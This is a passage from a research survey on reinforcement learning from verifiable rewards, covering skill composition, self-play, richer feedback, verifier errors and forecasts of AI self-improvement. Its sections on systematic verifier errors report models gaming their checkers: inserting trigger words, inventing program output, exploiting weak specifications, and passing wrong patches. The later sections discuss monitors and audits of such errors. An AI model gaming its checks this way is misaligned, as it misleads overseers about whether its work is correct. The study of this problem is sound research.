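In other experiments too, practising skills separately was often not enough for models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning but usually failed when a problem required two of them together. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training gave the models no reason to combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills did not reliably help with combined tasks. The earlier table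 of 20-step tasks may therefore overstate how much practising single steps helps.

A system can make new problems by combining existing ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that the model needs the answer to the first to solve the second. Adding these pairs to training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three problems from 46% to 74%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 58% to 78%.

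How hard a combination is to learn depends on its form as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and new arrangements of operations. The models learned shallow, balanced arrangements first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones of the same depth.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can create deeper combinations or only preserve what SFT has taught. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* supports the first view. Its experiment used a symbol-rewriting task for which the researchers knew the whole pretraining distribution. After training with a pass/fail reward, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts.

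Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, reached the opposite conclusion in experiments on writing programs. A few supervised fine-tuning examples that could not be solved by a simpler shortcut were enough to teach composition, and reinforcement learning maintained that ability without deepening it.

In the arithmetic experiments in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026), a model learned from examples with two to five steps, then practised on problems with six to nine steps using reinforcement learning. Its accuracy rose above 95% when the examples included working both forwards and backwards, but levelled off at 50% to 60% when they included only one of these methods. Reinforcement learning helped the model choose between methods and apply them to longer problems, but no new method appeared.

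What a model can do before training may explain some of this disagreement. The string-function model already solved some Level 2 problems before it trained on them, so the verifier had correct combinations to reward. A curriculum can build on a combination that occasionally works, but it still needs a source for the first working combination.

### Tasks that the system writes itself

In self-play for language models, one model writes tasks as the "proposer" and attempts them as the "solver". Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, did this with short computer programs and no human-written training tasks. A Python interpreter ran each program, which gave the system a reliable answer to check against. The solver had to predict a program's output, find an input that produced a given output, or write a program to match some examples.

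A proposer can easily create tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check. For instance, it can multiply two prime numbers and ask the solver to recover them from the product. It can then adjust the difficulty by changing the size of the primes. Making sure that the solver learns something useful is much harder.

Some systems reward the proposer when the solver passes about half the time, but the solver may learn nothing useful from a task with that pass rate. For example, the proposer could ask for a single bit of a secure scrambling function's output. The solver would have to guess, and would pass half the time. Each verdict would carry a full bit of information, but there would be no pattern the solver could learn.

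Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use epiplexity to make this distinction. They argue that tasks must contain structure that the solver has not yet learned but can learn with its current computing power. They propose three conditions for continued progress:

- Improvements in the solver must also improve the proposer and the verifier, so that the tasks and feedback keep up.
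- The model's capacity must grow, through more parameters or more computation per answer.
- The system must seek out new information, such as documents or interactive environments.

Liu and colleagues also describe how existing systems stall. The proposer in Absolute Zero tended to write trivial functions such as f(x) = x. Other self-play systems peaked early and then got worse, or needed carefully tuned prompts to keep their tasks sensible. Systems that also train their own verifier can reward confident mistakes, and some need occasional correct answers from outside to prevent this.

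These failures are good evidence that self-play does not automatically produce a useful curriculum. They are weaker evidence for the third condition, since AlphaZero needed no outside information beyond the rules of each game. A loop may stall because its proposer is poor or its model is too small, even when plenty remains to learn.

AlphaProof is a more encouraging example. For each of its hardest problems, a language model wrote large numbers of variants, and AlphaProof trained on these, with Lean checking the proofs, before returning to the original. The variants worked as intermediate tasks that no person had written, although people had chosen the original problems and the language model had learned from human mathematics.

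### What would show that a system can invent its own stages

The main disagreement is over whether a system can keep inventing useful intermediate tasks without new outside information. It cannot do so for arbitrary facts, such as a random secret, because an intermediate task about the secret is useful only if something with access to the secret checks the answer. Where rules determine the answers, as in mathematics, the problem is finding tasks that lead towards the goal.

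The string functions would make a good first test. Researchers could give the system all the definitions and a Python interpreter, so running a program would reveal nothing the system could not work out itself. It would start with single functions and a few pairs, then write all its later tasks itself. Researchers would test it on hidden problems with 4, 8, 16 and 32 functions. No teacher could help, and nobody could use the test scores to adjust the training.

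Three comparison runs would use the same amount of computation. One would keep training on pairs, and another would follow a human-made sequence of increasing depth. The third would train on self-written tasks picked at random, but matched in pass rate to the tasks the system chose. If the system did better with its own choices than with random ones, and kept solving deeper tasks over dozens of rounds, it would have found useful stages and not just tasks of the right difficulty. If it stalled while the human-made sequence kept working, the weakness would be in how it chose tasks. If both stalled at the same depth, the cause would more likely be the model's capacity or the training method.

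Success with string functions may not carry over to mathematics, because nesting one more function is an obvious way to make a task harder, while a useful lemma is much harder to recognise. A stronger test would collect theorems that the base model failed to prove in, say, 10,000 attempts each. One copy of the system would write and prove its own lemmas in Lean, with no new texts or human-written problems, and train on those proofs. Another would spend the same amount of computation attempting the theorems directly. If the first copy proved many more of the theorems, and kept proving new ones in later rounds, it would have supplied its own intermediate tasks.

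## Whether feedback has to stay at one bit, and what verifier errors cost

A failed test usually produces more information than the word "fail". The software that ran it may record which input broke the code, where the program crashed and how many other tests passed. Plain RLVR discards these details. A system that learned from them might need far fewer attempts, and might make progress on tasks it never passes.

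Verdicts can also be wrong, which the calculations so far mostly leave out. Some errors only slow learning, but others train the model to exploit the verifier.

### When words beat a score

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) compares four kinds of feedback on a problem whose hidden solution has L steps, with S options for each step. It measures difficulty by the longest series of attempts in which each attempt's score is still uncertain after feedback on all the earlier ones. The last column omits constants.

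| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows like | 20 steps, 10 options each |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 10²⁰ |
| Position of the first wrong step | S × L | 200 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 20 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

The position of the first wrong step has 21 possible values, counting "none", so reporting it conveys at most 4.4 bits. After a random guess it conveys only about 0.5 bits, but that is still far more than a pass/fail verdict on the same guess, which conveys less than 10⁻¹⁸ bits because failure is almost certain.

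Verbal feedback helps only if the learner can tell which explanations of the problem fit it, and if the true explanation fits at least as well, on average, as any other. If the feedback also distinguishes between any two explanations that predict different scores, then by this measure learning from it is never harder than learning from scores. It is easier when the words rule out explanations that a score would leave open, which random text does not do.

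The theory describes an agent that keeps a set of possible explanations and discards those that conflict with the feedback. Changing a network's weights so that it does better next time, when it no longer has the feedback, is a separate problem.

### Partial credit and scores for steps

Partial credit is the easiest way to get more information from a verifier. If the verifier runs ten tests and reports how many passed, the result has 11 possible values and can carry up to 3.5 bits. A list of which tests passed can carry up to 10 bits. Neither requires writing new tests, although GRPO can use only a single number per attempt.

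Lenient marking can also stop a model from improving. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal sums with a verifier that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, nearly all the wrong answers were close enough to pass, so the verdicts contained little useful signal. Accuracy levelled off below what exact marking achieved. A graded score that was higher for the exact answer than for close ones might have avoided this.

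Process rewards mark each step right or wrong, so the marks on a 20-step solution can carry up to 20 bits. The marks have to come from people, which is expensive, or from a scoring model trained on human labels.

Scoring models have a poor record as training targets. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and report that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large public set of graded steps, are wrong. When researchers trained a model against one scoring model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared once they rephrased the answers, so much of the gain had come from style. In another case, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71% to 31% during training on a process reward model's scores.

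### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an attempt, and a teacher model then computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

log₂ π_teacher(token) − log₂ π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the reward is −3.3. An attempt of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 rewards, so the amount of feedback grows with the length of the attempt.

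Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as arithmetic and overlooked that the ice would melt. The large penalties fell on the phrases that began this mistaken approach. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it.

On-policy distillation can take much less GPU time than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab cites results from the Qwen3 team in which reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it from the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

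A second experiment shows more clearly where the teacher's information comes from. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and used an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation.

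The first run had already done the searching, so the copy did not discover anything. By the data processing inequality, if the first run put at most n bits about the marking rule into the teacher, distillation can pass on at most n bits about that rule, however many tokens the teacher scores. The many extra bits per attempt describe the teacher's behaviour, which explains how a student could roughly match its teacher on AIME 2024 after 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem. The cost comparisons leave out the expense of training the teacher.

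Feedback from a teacher can also make a student worse, because the token scores measure agreement with the teacher rather than correctness. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used an earlier version of it as the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family lowered the student to the same level, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student.

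The scores also become less useful in long attempts, as the student's text drifts away from what the teacher would write. When Li and colleagues let the teacher take over after 1,000 tokens of the student's work, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points. Distillation therefore helps least on long tasks, where a single pass/fail verdict also provides the least information per token.

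### Error messages and critiques

A model can also act as its own teacher if it receives extra information after the attempt. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) call their version SDPO in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. The model writes a program, and the software runs it and collects any error messages. The same model then rescores every token of its program with those messages in the prompt. In one example, a function returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The rescoring flagged only the part of the code that set the end of the range.

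On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) later reported that SDPO again beat GRPO, by 4.3 points on one measure and 6.2 on another, and that a newer method, DistIL, did slightly better than both.

SDPO's gain came partly from the error messages and partly from better use of one-bit verdicts. When Hübotter and colleagues gave the self-teacher only the program's output, the trained model scored 39.9%. When they gave it only a correct program from the same group of attempts, the model scored 42.6%, and with both it scored 48.3%. The model had written those correct programs itself, and pass/fail verdicts had identified them. SDPO also beat GRPO on science questions and tool use with no feedback beyond the verdicts,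 averaging 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%.

Error messages matter most before the first success, when every verdict is a fail. On very hard programming problems, which the base model solved less than 3% of the time even with 64 attempts, SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling. But the messages reveal something about the tests, and in the main programming experiment, the training tests were a random half of the tests used for the final score.

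Running a program takes little compute, and once the tests exist, nobody has to write the error messages. Critiques in ordinary language have to be written by a person or a model. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters. In one method, the learner revised its answer after reading the critique, then learned to produce good revisions without seeing it. In the other, it learned both to solve the task and to predict the critique. The table shows accuracy on a first answer, with no critique available.

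| Task | Before training | GRPO | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, the method based on revisions did worse, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critic was about 29 times the size of the learner, so some of the learner's gains probably came from knowledge the larger model already had.

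Extra information can even teach bad habits. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching the web. When its prompt included about five snippets of evidence per question, supplied by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent's accuracy rose from 46% to 82%, but it took only 3.5 steps per question instead of 17.7. An agent that copied this informed version learned to stop searching too early. The researchers got better results when they used the verdict to determine whether to reward or penalise an attempt, and used the informed version only to adjust the size of the change at each step of a failed attempt. After 100 training steps, this method matched or beat 200 steps of GRPO.

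### Random errors

Suppose a model passes half the time and the software flips 10% of the verdicts at random. The verdict still has an entropy of 1 bit, but part of that is noise. With a pass rate of p and a flip rate of q, the information about correctness is

I = h(p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q) − h(q)

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, so the learner needs nearly twice as many episodes to get the same information.

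The loss is worse on hard tasks. At a true pass rate of 1%, the same flip rate cuts the information from 0.081 bits to 0.025. The verifier then passes 10.8% of attempts, and about 92% of those passes are mistakes.

Even so, the average update still points the right way. Let J be the share of correct attempts that the verifier passes minus the share of incorrect attempts that it passes. The average noisy reward is then

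share of incorrect attempts passed + J × true verdict

The baseline removes the constant term, so the noise multiplies the average update by J before any division by the standard deviation. In the example, J = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that noise mostly slows learning when J is above zero, and that more computation cannot help when J is zero or below. For the same J, wrongly passing bad attempts tends to do more damage than wrongly failing good ones.

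Experiments show that training can tolerate many verifier errors, with exceptions. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 even though the rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when the verifier misjudged 5% of both good and bad programs, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30%. But the peak was still 0.781 at 50%, where the verdicts were random. Most of the score therefore did not depend on the verdicts, so the small drop between 5% and 30% makes the tolerance look greater than it was.

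### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A verifier's errors are random if their probability depends only on whether the attempt is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other feature of the attempt, such as a keyword or a format. If a verifier flips 10% of verdicts at random, marking the same attempt 100 times and taking the majority verdict would almost certainly give the right one. If it always passes answers containing a certain word, it would pass a wrong answer containing that word all 100 times.

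Egashira and colleagues tested this with the decimal sums. Random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. The same was true of a verifier that rejected correct answers in one common format, because the models learned to avoid that format. Accuracy suffered much more when the verifier passed every answer containing a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that one model reached 85.6% with accurate verdicts. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the chosen word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The model could add "Certainly" to a properly worked answer, but "python" led it to write code it could not run and invent the output.

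The filtered model explains why more training does not help. Every verdict may carry information, but that information is about which answers the verifier accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose a base model gives correct answers 1% of the time and wrong answers that pass 3% of the time. Restricting it to answers that pass gives a recorded pass rate of 100% and a true accuracy of 25%. The policy gradient can do worse, because it favours answers that are already common. In the earlier model with a separate score for each answer, if there is one correct answer and one wrong answer that passes, true accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero.

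Real verifiers have many such flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that on 28.5% of a sample of software repair tasks, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. In another experiment, the judge was a language model that tended to accept stock openings, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". Formal verification can have flaws too. In the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The share of reward from verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but partly because the models exploited specifications that did not fully describe the task. After Tan removed the weak tasks and let the model revise its work using the checker's messages, the pass rate rose from 9.7% to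 31.1%.

Verifier flaws do not always lead to large-scale cheating. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined training on ordinary, incomplete unit tests. The share of wrong programs among those that passed stayed flat or fell, although close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. A flaw is most dangerous when the model triggers it fairly often at the start and gains a lot each time. Scattered gaps in a set of tests may not give the model a trick that works across many tasks.

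### What verdicts alone cannot correct

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask whether a developer could find and remove such errors using only the records of a training run. They assume that the verifier passes every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The same verifier could be used in two cases, one where every passing answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Its verdicts are identical in both, so the prompts, attempts, gradients and weights also follow the same distribution.

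A monitor limited to these records therefore cannot tell the two cases apart, even with more verdicts from the same verifier. Even a developer who knew that some passing answers were wrong could not be sure which ones. No automatic correction can guarantee fewer wrong answers without risking correct ones, because the records would be the same if the correct answers were wrong and the wrong ones correct.

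The proof allows any passing answer to be the wrong one, even "4" for 2 + 2. It leaves out what a monitor already knows, and a monitor that can do arithmetic could catch many errors by checking the sums itself. The result therefore limits what verdicts can prove by themselves, but it does not make every kind of cheating undetectable.

Moya and colleagues show that auditing passing answers can compensate for a flawed verifier. They trained a small model to replace digits according to a rule, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added audits that revealed whether a passing answer was correct, and used the results to train the model away from wrong answers. When they audited every passing answer, 97.2% of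 the model's answers were correct. When they audited a quarter of them, 95.2% were.

In a run as long as R1-Zero's, with 5.3 million episodes, auditing a quarter of the passes would mean about 660,000 audits if half the attempts passed. People could not do that many by hand, though a lower audit rate might be enough.

### What a system could supply for itself

Error messages are the easiest extra feedback to obtain without people. A compiler, interpreter or proof checker can produce them for any program or proof the system writes, and self-distillation can turn them into feedback on each token. But the system needs to be capable enough to understand its mistakes. SDPO, a self-distillation method, did worse than GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters.

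Partial credit is as easy to compute as a pass/fail result if good tests exist, but writing those tests is harder. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the correct repair. A system can also train its own scorer for intermediate steps, as long as it keeps checking the scores against final results.

A system can learn a discovery from a teacher only if the discovery has already been made. It can, however, recover lost skills by using an earlier version of itself as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on company documents, which lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model raised the score to 83%, and the trained model kept what it had learned from the documents. A system could also search at length for a solution and then distil the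 result, but the search would still depend on a verifier.

Audits are the hardest to supply, because they must not share the verifier's mistakes. Adding more AI judges helps less than one might expect. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar errors that together they counted for about two independent votes. For mathematics and programming, a system can instead use computation for extra tests or formal proofs. Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof matches the formal statement, so someone still has to check that the statement describes the intended problem.

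## What the limits imply for forecasts of self-improvement

Some people take the small amount of information in pass/fail feedback as a reason to expect AI systems to improve themselves slowly. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. A self-improving system learns mainly from verdicts on its own attempts.
2. Each verdict supplies at most one bit, and the attempts that matter most are getting longer.
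3. How much the system can improve depends on how many bits the verdicts supply.
4. Extra computation cannot make up the shortage at an affordable price.
5. Skills learned on tasks that a program can check do not carry over to other tasks.

If all five hold, improvement with little human input will be slow, or will stay within a few subjects that programs can check.

The second premise is mostly safe because the one-bit limit is a theorem. The third holds for arbitrary facts, such as a random secret, but it is false as a general rule because a system can work out a great deal about mathematics or chess from rules it already has. The other three depend on evidence about how AI companies train and use their models.

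### Projects that take a month

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative quotes Newman's remark that, for month-long projects, one bit a month would be "a slow way to make progress". But a developer would run many projects in parallel. A million copies of a model could each take on a project, giving the developer a million pass/fail results after a month. Those results would be worth at most a million bits, or about 80,000 bits at a pass rate of 1%. Both figures are far above the 208 bits in the 13-parameter update that made a model better at mathematics.

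Running projects in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for results. If each round lasts a month, the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run would take nearly 870 years at one step per round. The developer could stagger the projects so that some finish every day, but each result would still come from an attempt that an older version of the model began a month earlier.

A project that takes a person a month need not take a model a month. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes a million tokens, Ord's guess for a long task, in under three hours. Writing non-stop for a month at that speed would produce about 260 million tokens. Pass/fail feedback on a million projects provides at most a million bits. At 260 million tokens each, those projects would use 26 times as many tokens as Ord's estimate for the whole of GPT-4's pretraining. At a million tokens each, they would use a tenth of that estimate.

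When a project takes a month, the cause is usually something outside the model, such as a clinical trial or a large training run. Projects like these produce plenty of information along the way, including failed tests and early results. Newman's figure is based on the assumption that training uses only the final pass/fail result.

Newman also thinks current models learn too little from each experience. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares a teenager, who learns to drive in under 100 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have logged millions of hours and were still working up to motorways and snow. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the teenager has had years of practice at seeing and moving. But it suggests that better learning methods could get much more out of a month-long project than current ones do.

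### How gains grow with computation

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord uses charts that OpenAI published for its o1 and o3 models as direct evidence of how much computation reinforcement learning needs. In the o1 charts, letting the model use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score on the AIME contest from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculates, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training computation. The o3 chart has a similar slope.

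Ord compares this with pretraining by using the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, where each model used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Other researchers had estimated that matching a 100-fold increase in training takes about 1,000 times as much computation per answer. Reinforcement learning seems to need twice as many tenfold increases as longer answers do, six instead of three, so one GPT-sized step would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

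The early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training computation because companies started from such a small base. Raising reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of the pretraining computation adds only about 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that October that companies could not scale reinforcement learning much further without large increases in total computation.

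Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is limited. The charts contain few data points, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI agrees that much of the gain comes from longer answers, but estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

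Khatri and colleagues (2025) studied the question more systematically in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU hours. They fitted this curve to a model's score R after an amount of computation C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the score that training approaches but never passes, and C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain. B controls how steeply the score rises. Going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much computation, which is 81 times if B = 1 and about 6,600 times if B = 0.5. Khatri and colleagues found that some choices in the training recipe change A, while many others mainly change how quickly the model approaches it.

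Doubling B halves the number of tenfold increases that a given gain requires, so Ord's 10,000-fold increase would become 100-fold. Epoch AI notes that in a study of these scaling laws, performance with the best recipe rose more than twice as steeply as with GRPO on comparable tests. Those runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the slopes might differ at larger scales. Still, an estimate of the required increase based on the recipes of 2024 and 2025 could be wrong by orders of magnitude within a few years.

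The one-bit ceiling does not predict the poor scaling, though Ord notes that the scaling fits the small amount of information in each verdict. Ten times as many episodes can supply ten times as many bits, but in the charts they add only a fixed number of percentage points. Pretraining also needs a huge increase in computation for each step of improvement, although it supplies far more information per token.

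### Deep but narrow gains

Ord's main prediction is that gains will become narrower as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of training. Reinforcement learning took DeepMind's game-playing systems far beyond human ability, but practice on one Atari game usually got in the way of learning another, and a system that was superhuman at Go could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining produced broader abilities. It covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specially chosen, and people kept discovering abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4 that the developers had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises in future, and he expects a high score on a targeted test to be weaker evidence of a model's other abilities.

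The experiments by Cheng and colleagues partly support this. On many tasks outside mathematics, their reinforcement learning helped one model and harmed the other. The researchers also used SFT to train the models on 40,000 written solutions to mathematics problems. SFT supplies much more information per example than reinforcement learning, yet it led to more forgetting outside mathematics, and Gemma got worse on all of those tasks. A lack of bits is therefore probably not the main reason for narrow gains. A narrow set of examples can also produce narrow gains, even when every token provides a target.

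If so, developers can broaden the gains by training on more subjects, provided they can build reliable verifiers for them. Epoch AI reports that much of the work since o1 and o3 has gone into extending reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and programming.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, observes that as of late 2026 GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot do the job of a video editor. He also notes that it is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything. GPT-6 differs from GPT-3 in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so these observations don't show which kind of training produced the broad improvement.

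### Models that improve their successors

Narrow skills could still lead to general progress if one of them is AI research. A model can write better training code, select better data or design experiments for the next model, which may then train on trillions of tokens. The one-bit ceiling applies directly only to a model that trains on verdicts about its own attempts, so it does not limit how much the next model can learn from data the earlier one improved.

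Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 programs for filtering training text, tests each by training a small model, and keeps the best. That choice provides at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. If each round's winning filter made training 10% more efficient, ten rounds would make it 2.6 times as efficient, with only about 100 bits of selection. The system would have to train 10,000 small models to get those bits, and later improvements would probably be harder to find. The process would mainly require computation for experiments and effort to find good ideas.

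Patel argues that AI research suits this kind of search because it has good automatic measures. One is held-out loss, a model's average surprisal on text excluded from its training data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The main improvements in data came from filtering and synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in another subject. Patel also notes that a method invented for one task can prove useful for many. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, and it is now the design behind current language models.

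Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel discusses, replied that most of the work is choosing a measure that a system cannot game. Held-out loss is hard to fake if the text is new to the model. But a filter that lowers the loss on one collection of text may just favour text like it, and a lower loss does not guarantee better judgement about research. A system that searches thousands of filters is also more likely to find one that exploits a flaw in the measure.

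The ceiling can still have an indirect effect, because reinforcement learning is one way to train an AI system to do research. If the only way to test a research idea were to train a full-sized successor, each bit of feedback would require an entire training run. Developers therefore need small experiments whose results predict what will happen at full scale. Where those exist, as they do for many changes to data and training code, the first premise of the argument for slow self-improvement fails.

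### What AI companies measured in 2026

The most detailed outside evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

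Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the main measure, an internal index combining many benchmarks, has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before since October 2025, with a METR 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase.

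Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The evidence is also skewed towards tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well the result applies to more complex work. But METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

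If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have increased the work of researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. Progress in AI comes partly from more training computation and partly from better software, which gets more out of the same computation. Let their growth rates be g_c and g_s. To double the total without speeding up the growth of computation, software progress must speed up by a factor of

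[2(g_s + g_c) − g_c] / g_s = 2 + g_c/g_s

To double the overall rate of progress while computation keeps growing at the same rate, software progress must become 3 times as fast if the two rates started out equal, and 2.5 times as fast if computation was growing half as fast as software. Software progress needs both researchers' work and computation for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of software progress grows with the square root of their product, so tripling it with the same computation takes nine times as much work. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12.

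Other evidence suggests a smaller number. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the square-root formula implies that useful output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

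Staff estimates deserve particular caution. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up.

OpenAI has published more about individual tasks. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) reports the company's estimate that its agents do three days' work for every day its researchers work. People still set the priorities, judged the results and decided which models to scale up or release.

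The November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Doubling an agent's success rate on short tasks raises its success rate on long projects by much more. If a project consists of ten such tasks with independent outcomes, the agent's chance of finishing it alone rises about a thousandfold, from 0.00004% to 0.04%, though it would still almost always need a person's help. The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give to agents, so it would rise even with the same model if researchers have learned to hand over more suitable work.

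In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computation and organisational investment.

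In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors. His remark and the October report can both be right if this help has become an important part of the work but has not yet sped up progress. It may also have begun to speed up progress since the report. Kavukcuoglu's remark includes no measurement that would show which is the case.

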